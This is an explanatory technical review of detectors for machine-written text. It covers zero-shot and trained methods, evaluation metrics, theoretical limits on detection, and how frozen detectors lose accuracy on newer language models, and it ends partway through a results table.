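# How fast machine-text detectors lose accuracy as new language models appear

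## How detectors work and what it means for one to decay

A machine-text detector is a program that judges whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Researchers were building detectors before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and teachers, publishers and conference organisers have used them since. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) report in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* that in 2026 the NeurIPS conference ran a commercial detector over every submission to one of its tracks and rejected 178 of them, 18.4% of the track, without review. A detector's errors can force an honest author to contest an accusation or lead a reviewer to take machine prose for the author's own.

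The generator is the language model that produced the text being tested, and generators change quickly. *EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI updated GPT-4o roughly every three months. Each dated release is a version, and the versions under one major name or number, such as GPT-4 or GPT-5, make up a generation. A frozen detector is one that nobody updates while new generators appear, and it has decayed if it loses accuracy as the generators change.

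Detectors can work because language models choose words differently from people. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model builds text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a sampling rule picks one. Some rules always take the most probable token. Others draw at random from the *k* most probable (top-k sampling), or from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to *p* (top-p sampling). All of these rules favour tokens that the model gives a high probability, while people choose words to fit what they mean and use improbable ones more often. Wu and colleagues also list coarser differences in machine text: a smaller vocabulary, less emotional intensity, more nouns and conjunctions, and answers about twice as long as human ones.

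Detectors use these differences in two ways. A zero-shot detector scores a passage using the probabilities that an existing language model assigns to its words, and needs no labelled examples. A trained detector is a classifier fitted to many passages labelled "human" or "machine". Both kinds can go out of date, but the part that goes out of date is different in each.

### Zero-shot detectors

The oldest method needs only a language model to do the scoring, and a threshold. The program runs the passage through this scoring model, reads off the probability of each token in turn, takes logarithms and averages them:

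$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $x_{<i}$ is everything before token $i$. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 have an average log-probability of −0.71. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.2, the average is −2.30, and the token with probability 0.01 accounts for most of the difference. The detector flags passages whose average is above the threshold. Many papers reverse the sign and call the result log-perplexity, so machine text has low perplexity. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2020) describes a 2019 version of this baseline, in which OpenAI researchers used GPT-2 to score text that might have come from GPT-2.

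A low average probability can reflect the prompt rather than the writer. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this the capybara problem, after a prompt asking for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. GPT-4's answer is predictable given that prompt. But a detector has only the answer, and without the prompt, "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are an improbable pair, so the machine text looks human. Later methods therefore compare the passage's probability with a baseline for what it ought to be, and they differ mainly in where that baseline comes from.

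DetectGPT, by Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), gets its baseline by rewriting the passage. The program blanks out two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone, and a separate gap-filling model, T5, supplies replacements. After about 100 such rewrites the program computes the perturbation discrepancy:

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\left[\log p(\tilde{x})\right]$$

where $x$ is the passage and $\tilde{x}$ a rewrite of it. Text sampled from a model tends to sit near a local peak of that model's own probability function, so almost any small change lowers the probability and $d$ comes out large. Human text usually sits on no such peak. Changes to it may raise or lower the probability, and $d$ stays near zero. Mitchell and colleagues show that $d$ approximates how sharply the log-probability function curves downward around the passage, hence the talk of "curvature" in this literature.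 On news articles from the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95 where the best earlier zero-shot method reached 0.81. AUROC is the chance that a random machine text gets a higher machine score than a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In its standard form, DetectGPT uses the generator as the scoring model, because the peak it tests for is specific to that model's probability function. Mitchell and colleagues tested all nine pairings of three generators and three scoring models, and detection worked best when the same model filled both roles.

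A hundred rewrites per passage is slow. Fast-DetectGPT, by Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), drops the rewriting and looks at alternatives one token at a time. It keeps the passage's own preceding words fixed at every position and considers which other tokens a model might have put there. The conditional probability of a set of alternatives $\tilde{x}$ is

$$p_\theta(\tilde{x}\mid x)=\prod_j p_\theta(\tilde{x}_j\mid x_{<j})$$

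and the score, the conditional probability curvature, is

$$d(x)=\frac{\log p_\theta(x\mid x)-\tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}},\qquad \tilde{\mu}=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim q}\left[\log p_\theta(\tilde{x}\mid x)\right],\qquad \tilde{\sigma}^2=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim q}\left[\left(\log p_\theta(\tilde{x}\mid x)-\tilde{\mu}\right)^2\right]$$

The scoring model $p_\theta$ assigns probabilities to the tokens, and a sampling model $q$ generates the alternatives. A score of 3 means that the total log-probability of the passage's actual tokens is three standard deviations above the average for random draws at the same positions. In tests by Bao and colleagues, machine text typically scored around 3 and human text around 0. If one model does both jobs, the numerator is the old log-probability plus the model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its predictions are. Adding the entropy corrects for context,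 so an improbable word counts for little where every option was improbable. The calculation takes one pass through the model and ran about 340 times faster than DetectGPT.

Commercial generators often do not expose the probabilities needed to score a text with the same model that generated it. Fast-DetectGPT therefore usually substitutes two small open models, GPT-J for sampling and GPT-Neo-2.7B for scoring.

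Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, takes its baseline from a second language model. Its default pair is Falcon-7B ($F$) and Falcon-7B-Instruct ($I$), the same model after training to follow instructions. The score is a ratio:

$$B(s)=\frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}_{I}(s)}{\log \mathrm{X\text{-}PPL}_{F,I}(s)},\qquad \log \mathrm{X\text{-}PPL}_{F,I}(s)=-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}F(s)_i\cdot\log I(s)_i$$

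The numerator is the log-perplexity of the passage under $I$. In the denominator, $F(s)_i$ and $I(s)_i$ are the two models' probabilities for every possible next token at position $i$, so the cross-perplexity measures how improbable $F$'s likely choices are under $I$. The ratio thus compares the tokens in the passage with those a similar model would probably have produced. Human text averages about 1, and a score under 0.901 counts as machine-written. The capybara passage scored 0.73, although its raw perplexity was well above the average for human text. Famous human texts can also count as machine-written because models have memorised them. The US Constitution, for example, scored 0.76.

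Binoculars works without access to the generator, but only if the generator resembles the Falcon models more than a human writer does. Hans and colleagues speculate that this holds because current models share nearly identical components and train largely on web text from similar periods. This assumption about the industry may not stay true.

The effect of a poor match is clearest when the text stays the same and only the scoring model changes. Bao and colleagues ran DetectGPT on GPT-2's output and got an average AUROC of 0.99 with GPT-2 scoring, but 0.85 with GPT-Neo-2.7B scoring. On the same text, Fast-DetectGPT fell only from 0.997 to 0.983. But on news text from Llama 2, a model trained on different data, it scored 0.93 with Llama 2 supplying the probabilities and 0.70 with the stand-ins. Yu and colleagues expect this gap to widen over time, since the scoring model stays fixed while the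 generators become less like it.

### Trained detectors

A trained detector learns to classify text from labelled passages and has no scoring model. Developers usually start with RoBERTa, a language model that reads a whole passage at once and does not generate text. They add a small output layer with two classes and fine-tune the whole network, or continue its training, on the labelled passages to estimate the probability that a passage is machine-written. OpenAI trained the best-known public example on human texts from WebText, a collection of web pages, and machine texts from GPT-2. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, report about 95% accuracy on output from the largest GPT-2. They also found that training on text from larger GPT-2 models worked well for detecting text from smaller ones, and that mixing several sampling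 rules in the training data helped.

A classifier trained this way learns whatever features separate the human and machine text in its training set, and those features may not be typical of machine text in general. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) benchmarked RoBERTa and four similar networks. All five reached an AUROC of at least 0.994 on text like their training data, and all five did worse on text from another source. A trained detector's accuracy on a new generator therefore depends on how closely that generator resembles the ones in its training set.

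RADAR, by Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), tries to make the training set harder. It sets a RoBERTa-large detector against a paraphraser, a T5-large model that rewords machine text to escape detection. Training runs as follows:

1. A target language model, which stays fixed throughout, continues the openings of 160,000 human web documents. This gives each human text $x_h$ a machine counterpart $x_m$.
2. The paraphraser rewrites $x_m$ as $x_p$. Its reward is the probability $D(x_p)$ that the detector gives to $x_p$ being human, and a reinforcement-learning step adjusts the paraphraser to raise that reward.
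3. The detector then trains on all three texts, with the loss

$$L_D=-\mathbb{E}\log D(x_h)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\log\left(1-D(x_m)\right)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\log\left(1-D(x_p)\right)$$

4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the detector stops improving on held-out text.

The weight $\lambda$ of 0.5 offsets the two-to-one ratio of machine texts to human ones. Adversarial training made RADAR more robust to paraphrasing. When GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was not used in training, paraphrased the test passages, RADAR had an average AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.627 for OpenAI's RoBERTa detector. On unparaphrased text, RADAR did slightly worse than the RoBERTa detector, at 0.856 against 0.900.

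A detector that resists paraphrase can still lose accuracy on text from new generators. Hu and colleagues trained separate RADAR detectors on eight generators and tested each on the others. Even between closely related models, a detector can transfer well in only one direction. The detector trained on Vicuna, a chat-tuned relative of LLaMA, kept 95% of the achievable AUROC on LLaMA's text, but the detector trained on LLaMA kept only 68% on Vicuna's.

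Companies that sell detectors put most of their effort into avoiding false accusations. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how one such company, Pangram, trained its detector. It began with about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier to keep machine text out. Training on a random sample stopped improving the classifier at around 40,000 examples per genre, because most texts are easy to classify and the network learns nothing more from them. Pangram therefore ran the partly trained classifier on the remaining human documents to find ones it wrongly flagged as machine text. The company added up to 10,000 of these per genre to the training set, and for each one had a language model write a "synthetic mirror", a machine text of the same topic and length. It then retrained the classifier and repeated the search. By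 the company's own figures, the share of human texts wrongly flagged fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. The search corrects errors on human text, but detection of a new generator still depends on how closely that generator's text resembles the machine text the company has already collected.

### Measuring a detector

Almost every detector gives a text a score and classifies it as machine-written if the score is above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts above the threshold, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine texts above it. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither figure means much alone. Evaluations commonly set the threshold to flag 1% of human texts and report the TPR at that threshold, called the TPR at 1% FPR. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, so it doesn't require choosing one.

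That summary can flatter a detector. Suppose one scores 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts from 0 to 100, with these results:

| Machine score | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 10 | 50 |
| 60–89 | 90 | 650 |
| 30–59 | 300 | 250 |
| 0–29 | 600 | 50 |

Pairing each human text with each machine text gives a million pairs. The machine text falls in a higher band in 784,500 of them, and both fall in the same band in 164,000. Counting those ties as half gives 866,500, an AUROC of 0.87. Despite this AUROC, the detector catches only 50 of 1,000 machine texts, a TPR of 5%, when the threshold is set at 90 to flag only 1% of human texts. Lowering the threshold to 60 catches 70% of machine texts but wrongly flags 10% of human ones. The problem comes from ten human texts that outscore 95% of the machine texts, because they determine where the threshold must be to flag so few human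 texts, even though they hardly affect an average over a million pairs.

A larger share of accusations are false when machine text is rare. If 100 of 1,000 submissions are machine-written, the threshold at 90 flags about five of those and nine human-written ones, so most accusations are false.

Real scores with nearly equal AUROCs can also have quite different catch rates. Hans and colleagues tested cross-perplexity on its own, without the rest of the Binoculars ratio. On short stories, one variant had an AUROC of 0.86 and caught 10% of machine texts at 1% FPR. On news, another variant had an AUROC of 0.85 and caught 29%. The first variant did worse on student essays, with an AUROC of 0.80 and a catch rate of 4%. An AUROC well under 0.5 usually means that the score is being read in the wrong direction. Baidya and colleagues' perplexity detectors had this problem, and reached an AUROC of about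 0.91 once the researchers treated low perplexity as the sign of machine text.

For anyone who screens submissions, the TPR at a low FPR is therefore the more useful number, but it is harder to measure. Yu and colleagues use 150 human texts per genre, so a threshold set for a 1% FPR in a single genre would depend on one or two texts.

### Mismatch and convergence

A frozen detector can fail on a new generator because of mismatch or convergence. In mismatch, the detector relies on features of older models that the new model lacks, although the new model's text still differs from human text in other ways. For example, a classifier that depends on a few words GPT-4 uses unusually often will miss text from a successor that overuses different words. In convergence, machine text has moved so close to human text that any detector would have more trouble telling them apart. The total variation distance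 between the distributions of human and machine text, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far they differ, limits how well any detector can perform.

Fresh training data corrects mismatch for as long as someone keeps collecting it, but convergence has no such remedy. Both causes lower a frozen detector's TPR, so they can't be told apart from its TPR record alone.

Retraining can show whether a detector failed because of mismatch, meaning that the new generator's text still differs from human text but in ways the detector had not learned. The tester collects text from the new generator, trains a detector of the same design on it, sets the threshold on the same human texts as before, and measures the TPR on new-generator text held out from training. If detection returns to its old level, the failure was mismatch. This was the case when Nakajima and Mizuno ran the comparison on rewritten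 scientific abstracts. Detectors trained only on a vendor's earlier versions caught as few as 3.8% of the rewrites by one new version, while detectors trained on the version under test caught a median of 99.9% across the 23 versions in the study.

For a zero-shot detector, the equivalent step is to replace the scoring model with the new generator or a close relative. The comparison on Llama 2 text was a small example, with AUROC rising from 0.70 to 0.93 when the right model did the scoring. This step is often impossible with closed commercial models, which is one reason failures of zero-shot detectors are harder to diagnose.

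If retraining succeeds, usable differences still exist, but if it fails, they may not be gone, because the detector may be too weak to find them or may have had too few examples. On Wikipedia-style passages, for example, DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.99 for GPT-2 to 0.79 for the much larger GPT-NeoX, even though each model scored its own text, so a mismatch between models was not the cause. Convergence was not the main cause either. When Bao and colleagues ran Fast-DetectGPT on the same models and the same kind of passage, its AUROC fell only from 0.999 to 0.96, which shows that most of the signal that DetectGPT missed was still in the text.

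Accuracy also depends on how the detector is retrained. Nakajima and Mizuno trained one detector on all 23 versions together, and it still missed a third of the rewrites by the most difficult version. A detector trained on that version alone caught nearly all of its rewrites. Adding a new model to an old mixture is therefore a weaker test of retraining than training on the new model alone.

A retrained classifier may also appear to recover only because it has learned that the new model's answers are longer than the human ones or open with a stock phrase. Baidya and colleagues guard against this by pairing each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its word count. Emi and Spero remove openings such as "Sure! Here is an essay" before they test. Without such precautions, recovered accuracy is weak evidence that the writing itself still differs from human writing.

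### Differences that look like decay

A detector's lower accuracy on a newer generator shows decay only if nothing else changed between the two tests. Several other factors change detection rates as much as a new model does, and published studies rarely hold all of them constant.

Besides new generators, the most familiar cause of lost accuracy is a change in genre. Mitchell and colleagues found that OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors, strong on English news, did much worse on English biomedical answers and failed altogether on German news, although no newer generator was involved. Error rates on human writing also vary by genre. Before Pangram searched for hard examples, its classifier wrongly flagged 0.55% of news articles and 6.60% of emails, a twelvefold difference at the same threshold.

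Longer passages give a detector more evidence. The RoBERTa detector of Solaiman and colleagues needed about 100 tokens, or roughly 70 English words, to pass 90% accuracy. A new model that writes shorter answers than its predecessor will therefore look harder to detect, even if its style is the same.

Detection also depends on the request and the sampling rule. A model that continues a human opening, one that answers a question and one that rewords an existing text produce different kinds of prose. In tests by Mitchell and colleagues, using top-p sampling instead of plain sampling raised the AUROC of the simple log-probability method on news from 0.83 to 0.92 with the same five generators. The style of the prompt sometimes has little effect. When Hans and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model to write like a pirate, Binoculars missed only about 1% more. In the same paper, Binoculars caught 89.57%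 of the GPT-4 answers in an existing collection, but only 54 of 129 (about 42%) that the team generated from GPT-4 in March 2024 with prompts from that collection. The version of GPT-4, the choice of prompts or the length of the answers may explain the gap, but Hans and colleagues do not separate these effects.

The names "GPT-4" and "Llama 2" also each cover more than one model. Outside developers fine-tune open models or prune them (remove parts to make them smaller), and the altered models write differently. Yu and colleagues distinguish these changes from the updates that a publisher releases over time, and only the updates are relevant to decay with new releases.

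A change in the threshold alone can produce a false trend. If a vendor raises it to protect innocent authors, the detector will catch fewer machine texts from every generator, old and new. Emi and Spero therefore compare detectors at a fixed 1% FPR, but they could not do so for the rival product GPTZero because it returned a category and no usable score. They used its classifications as given, at an FPR of about 2%, which made its catch rate look somewhat better than it would have at 1%.

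## What theory says about detection as models write more like people

The total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text limits every detector, even one that knew exactly how likely each text was to come from either source. To define it, let $H(x)$ be the probability that a human writer produces the text $x$, and $M(x)$ the probability that the machine does. For any set of texts $A$, compare the chance that a machine text falls in the set with the chance that a human text does. TV is the largest gap over all possible sets, which equals half the sum of the differences over single texts:

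$$\mathrm{TV}=\max_A\,|M(A)-H(A)|=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x|M(x)-H(x)|$$

Suppose a question has only four possible replies:

| Reply | Human probability | Machine probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The differences are 0.10, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08, which add up to 0.40, so TV is half that, or 0.2. The set with the largest gap is replies A and B, which make up 90% of machine replies and 70% of human ones. A TV of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and a TV of 1 means no text could come from both.

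### The limits on any detector

Once its threshold is fixed, a detector amounts to a set of texts that it flags. Its TPR is the machine probability of that set and its FPR is the human probability, and the gap between them can't exceed TV:

$$\mathrm{TPR}\le\mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{TV}$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and $1-\mathrm{FPR}$, the share of human texts that the detector correctly passes. It is therefore at most $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) gives the limit in this form. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives the same result as a minimum error of $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$. A detector reaches this minimum by choosing whichever source is more likely to produce the text. Real detectors can only approximate this rule, because nobody knows either distribution.

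AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, bound it by taking the highest TPR that the inequality allows at every FPR and adding up the area:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le\int_0^1\min(u+\mathrm{TV},\,1)\,du=\frac{1}{2}+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

At a TV of 0.2, AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, balanced accuracy is at most 60%, and the TPR at 1% FPR is at most 21%. A better detector cannot exceed these limits if it is given the same text.

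The best possible detector may still fall well short of these caps. In the four-reply example, it has an AUROC of about 0.61. To keep its FPR at 1%, it can flag only one in thirty of the B replies, which catches 1.3% of machine replies, far below the cap of 21%. If the machine instead wrote exactly like a person 80% of the time and otherwise produced texts that no person would write, TV would again be 0.2, but a detector could catch nearly 21% at the same FPR. The catch rate at a strict threshold therefore depends on whether the machine produces some texts that people almost never write, which can't be determined from TV alone.

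### What a working detector shows

The same inequality gives a minimum for TV:

$$\mathrm{TV}\ge\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$$

If a detector catches 90% of machine texts while flagging 1% of human ones, TV is at least 0.89, apart from sampling error. That is strong evidence against convergence for the texts in the test, however the detector works. Ren and colleagues trained classifiers on single sentences from scientific abstracts and from language models' rewrites of them. When the training and test sentences came from the same model, balanced accuracy was almost always above 89%, which implies a TV of at least 0.78 for single sentences.

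A detector's poor performance does not set a maximum for TV. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, points out that low accuracy suggests a small TV only if there is reason to think the classifier is close to the best possible one. For example, by the AUROC bound, DetectGPT's result on GPT-NeoX's Wikipedia-style passages implies a TV of at least 0.35, but Fast-DetectGPT's result raises that minimum to 0.72. Better detectors could raise it further.

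The total variation distance (TV) between model and human text can be large because of a single difference. If 95% of a model's answers open with a stock phrase that people never use, TV is at least 0.95, even if the rest of the text matches human writing.

A result for one pair of human and machine text distributions also does not carry over to other pairs. Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human writing, since a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language produce different prose. Geng and Poibeau (2025) argue in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that machine text also varies, depending on the prompt and any later editing.

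This variety among people would limit detection even if models never improved again. Suppose a university requires an FPR of at most 1% for every student. Garland shows that the detector's TPR is then at most 1% plus the TV between the machine's writing and that of the student who writes most like it. If that distance is 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine essays, even if the average student writes nothing like a machine. Garland's figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured these distances for real students.

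High error rates for one group of writers don't prove that their writing overlaps with machine text, either. Schnell describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Detectors that another team built specifically for graduate admissions exam essays separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, with no sign of bias against non-native writers. The comparison is imperfect because the populations differ, but it suggests that at least some of the errors in the 2023 test came from the detectors' reliance on low perplexity.

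### Longer texts and more samples

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply to Sadasivan and colleagues that a small total variation distance (TV) between single human and machine texts makes detection hard only when the detector has just one text to judge. Someone investigating a suspected bot account can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent draws from one source, either all human or all machine, the TV between human and machine collections rises towards 1 as the number of posts grows, unless the distributions of human and machine posts are identical.

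Their proof starts from the set of texts with the largest gap, in which a machine text is more likely to fall than a human one by $\delta$, the TV for a single text. The detector counts how many of the $n$ samples fall in that set and puts its threshold halfway between the counts expected from a human and from a machine. A standard inequality limits the chance that either count lands on the wrong side to $e^{-n\delta^2/2}$, so

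$$\mathrm{TV}_n\ge 1-2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

where $\mathrm{TV}_n$ is the distance between collections of $n$ samples.

To see the effect, suppose human and machine posts differ in only one way: some feature appears in 40% of human posts and 60% of machine posts. TV for one post is 0.2. The best detector calls an account a machine if more than half of its posts have the feature, with these results:

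| Posts read | Machine accounts caught | Human accounts wrongly flagged | Actual TV of the collections | Minimum from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | none |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 0.69 | none |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 201 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.996 | 0.96 |

The number of samples needed grows as $1/\delta^2$. If the feature appeared in 49% of human posts and 51% of machine posts (a TV of 0.02), the detector would need about 10,000 posts to do as well as it does here with 101. Detection would still be possible in principle, but few accounts have that many posts, and a teacher with one essay has only one sample.

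Chakraborty and colleagues also apply the argument to length, treating the sentences of a document as the samples. Independence is much less plausible here, because an author who writes one formal sentence will probably write another. If the first sentence fixed the style of all the rest, a hundred sentences would provide no more evidence than one. Schnell notes that extra text can never make the best possible detector worse, but that without further assumptions its error may not approach zero as the text gets longer.

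Chakraborty and colleagues do extend their theorem to dependent text. They divide a document into topics, with sentences that depend on each other within a topic but not across topics. If topic $j$ has $c_j$ sentences and a dependence of strength $\rho_j$ between 0 and 1, the proof requires

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (c_j-1)\rho_j<\frac{\delta}{2}$$

With ten-sentence topics and a dependence of 0.5, the left side is 0.45. For a TV of 0.2, the right side is 0.1, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a document of any length. Each new topic would still add some independent evidence, but accuracy would grow with the number of topics rather than the number of sentences.

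Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, without assuming independence, that as a model's output gets longer, its log-perplexity under that model approaches the average entropy of the model's predictions. A long passage whose log-perplexity is far from this average almost certainly came from somewhere else. But the test requires the model's probabilities, and it can only rule a model out, since a human text may happen to have a similar value.

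In experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, real detectors improved with more text. The AUROC of OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as passages got longer. A simple word-count classifier rose from 0.73 on single passages to 0.97 on pairs. If the classifier's scores follow roughly bell-shaped curves, doubling the independent evidence should raise its AUROC only from 0.73 to about 0.81. Something besides the extra evidence probably helped, perhaps the same passages recurring in many pairs.

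### Whether better models must converge on human writing

These bounds imply that detection gets harder as models improve only if better models have a lower TV from human text. Sadasivan and colleagues state this as an assumption and say that a precise analysis is difficult because estimating the true TV from a finite sample of texts is extremely hard.

They support it with two experiments. In one, small neural networks learned three-token sequences from an artificial language with known probabilities, and the larger networks came closer to the true distribution. In the other, the researchers compared GPT-2's output with the web pages of WebText. They sorted the vocabulary into five groups and replaced every token with its group label, which left few enough sequences to count. The estimated TV fell as the GPT-2 models got larger. But merging tokens hides differences, so the true TV could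 be much higher than these estimates and may not have fallen with them. Also, all the models in both experiments had learned only to predict the next token, and one would expect such models to converge.

Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, explain why. The average loss that next-token training reduces has two parts:

$$\text{loss}=\text{entropy of human text}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(H\,\|\,M)$$

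The entropy measures how unpredictable human text is, and no model can change it. A model can therefore lower its loss only by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far its probabilities are from the human ones. If tokens are independent and the FPR is fixed, the chance that the best detector misses a machine text of $n$ tokens shrinks roughly as $e^{-nD_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, with the divergence measured per token. Halving the divergence therefore doubles the length of text the detector needs. In *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, Liu reaches the same rule for how long a next-word predictor could go undetected under questioning by an ideal judge.

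A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, links this divergence to the earlier bounds:

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$$

The divergence here is for the whole passage, so it is summed over the tokens. Suppose a model's loss is 0.001 per token above the minimum, in natural-log units. Over 300 tokens the divergence is 0.3, so TV is at most 0.39 and the TPR at 1% FPR is at most 40%. If the excess loss is 0.01 per token, the formula gives a bound above 1, which sets no limit on the TPR. A next-word predictor must match human text extremely closely before this argument shows that a page of its output is hard to detect.

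It would never get all the way there. Researchers fit the loss of language models with a scaling law,

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* interprets $E$ as the entropy of natural text, which a model would reach only with infinite size and data. The sampling rule can add a further difference. Top-k and top-p sampling exclude improbable tokens entirely, so even a model with perfect probabilities would never produce some texts that people do write.

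The models people use also get further training after next-token prediction. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) calls convergence on human text "the intended goal of LLM training", but this describes only the first stage. Developers then train a model to follow instructions and to give answers that raters or automatic graders prefer, often in a consistent house style. This later training does not reward matching the frequencies of human prose. Suppose a base model, which has had only next-token training, reproduces human answers exactly, and 10% of those answers open with a direct summary. If raters like such openings and further training raises their share to 70%, TV rises from 0 to at least 0.6, even though the model has become more useful.

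Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that a model that helps people write well may have a "better (and different)" distribution than its users. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* notes more generally that a model can be superhuman at a task and still be easy to tell from a person. Direct comparisons of models before and after post-training fit this account. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), both versions continued the same human-written openings, and detectors flagged the post-trained versions' text more often.

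Greater capability may still make it easier to get a model to write like people on purpose. A stronger model can probably imitate a particular writer better when asked, and a developer could train it for that purpose. The gap between human and machine writing can also narrow as people pick up habits from the models they use. Geng and Poibeau expect this to happen but don't expect the gap to vanish, while Ren and colleagues regard full convergence as an open question.

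The theorems therefore limit detector performance at each value of TV but don't show how quickly TV will change. If TV fell from 0.99 to 0.90 over several generations of models, the highest possible TPR at 1% FPR would fall only from 100% to 91%. Over the same period, mismatch could lower a frozen detector's TPR from 95% to 5%, because the bounds set no minimum TPR.

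## Unchanged public detectors tested on newer models

Only experiments can show how much accuracy unchanged detectors lose in practice. Public detectors suit these experiments because researchers can download the same program years later and run it on text from models newer than the detector.

### The GPT-2 detector

OpenAI's RoBERTa detector for GPT-2 has the longest test record. In 2019, its developers tested it on 5,000 human web pages and 5,000 GPT-2 samples, each 510 tokens long and none of them used in training. It was about 95% accurate on the largest GPT-2 model.

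*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* also describes an early experiment with detectors across different generators. GPT-2 came in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers trained detectors on each size and tested them on all four. With top-p sampling, a detector trained on the smallest model was 99.3% accurate on that model's text but only 79.3% accurate on the largest model's. A detector trained on the largest model was 96.0% accurate on the same text, so most of the 20-point loss came from training and testing on different models. The remaining three points or so may mean that the larger model wrote more like people. The researchers concluded that text from larger models would become harder to detect.

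Changing the sampling rule reduced accuracy more than changing the model did. A detector trained on top-k samples from the largest GPT-2 was 99.1% accurate on other top-k samples, but 50.2% accurate, no better than guessing, on plain samples from the same model.

In later tests on newer models, the detector retained little of its accuracy. Yu and colleagues ran both released sizes of the detector, "base" and "large", on text from newer OpenAI models. The AUROCs were 0.66 and 0.67 on the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about 0.51 for both on the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. On GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from July 2024, they were 0.55 and 0.58. *DetectAnyLLM* (Fu, Guo and Li, 2025) tested the same two detectors on 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and reported AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.47. With the threshold set to flag 5% of human texts, the detectors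 caught 12.5% and 8.7% of machine texts, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have caught.

Newer generators don't explain all of the detector's low scores, because it can do almost as badly on GPT-2's text. *WAVEDETECT* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested the large version on RAID, a benchmark of 11 generators that covers many genres and sampling settings and includes texts altered to evade detection. The detector's AUROC was 0.61 on GPT-2's text and 0.60 on GPT-4's. Once the genres and sampling settings differed from those in its training data, testing it on a generator four years newer made almost no further difference.

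### EvoBench

A cleaner test changes only the generator. Yu and colleagues built EvoBench to do this, using 29 model versions from seven families. Of these, 23 are publishers' own releases in the GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude, Qwen and Llama 3 lines, and the other six are fine-tuned or pruned versions of Llama 2.

Each version received the same prompts for five datasets:

- News articles and short stories: write about 150 words that begin with a given human opening.
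- Peer reviews of scientific papers: write a review of about 150 words, again from a human opening.
- Biomedical questions from PubMed: answer in about 50 words.
- Social media posts: write a similar post with different words and sentences.

Each dataset has 150 human texts, and each version wrote 150 more for comparison, for a total of 21,750 machine texts. Yu and colleagues ran 14 detectors on them, five trained and nine zero-shot, with no information about which model had written each text. The zero-shot detectors used probabilities from GPT-J and GPT-Neo-2.7B, both released in 2021.

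The table gives the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT and RADAR on an early and a late release in each line, averaged over the five datasets.

| Models compared | Fast-DetectGPT | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, March to October 2024 | 0.91 → 0.65 | 0.84 → 0.82 |
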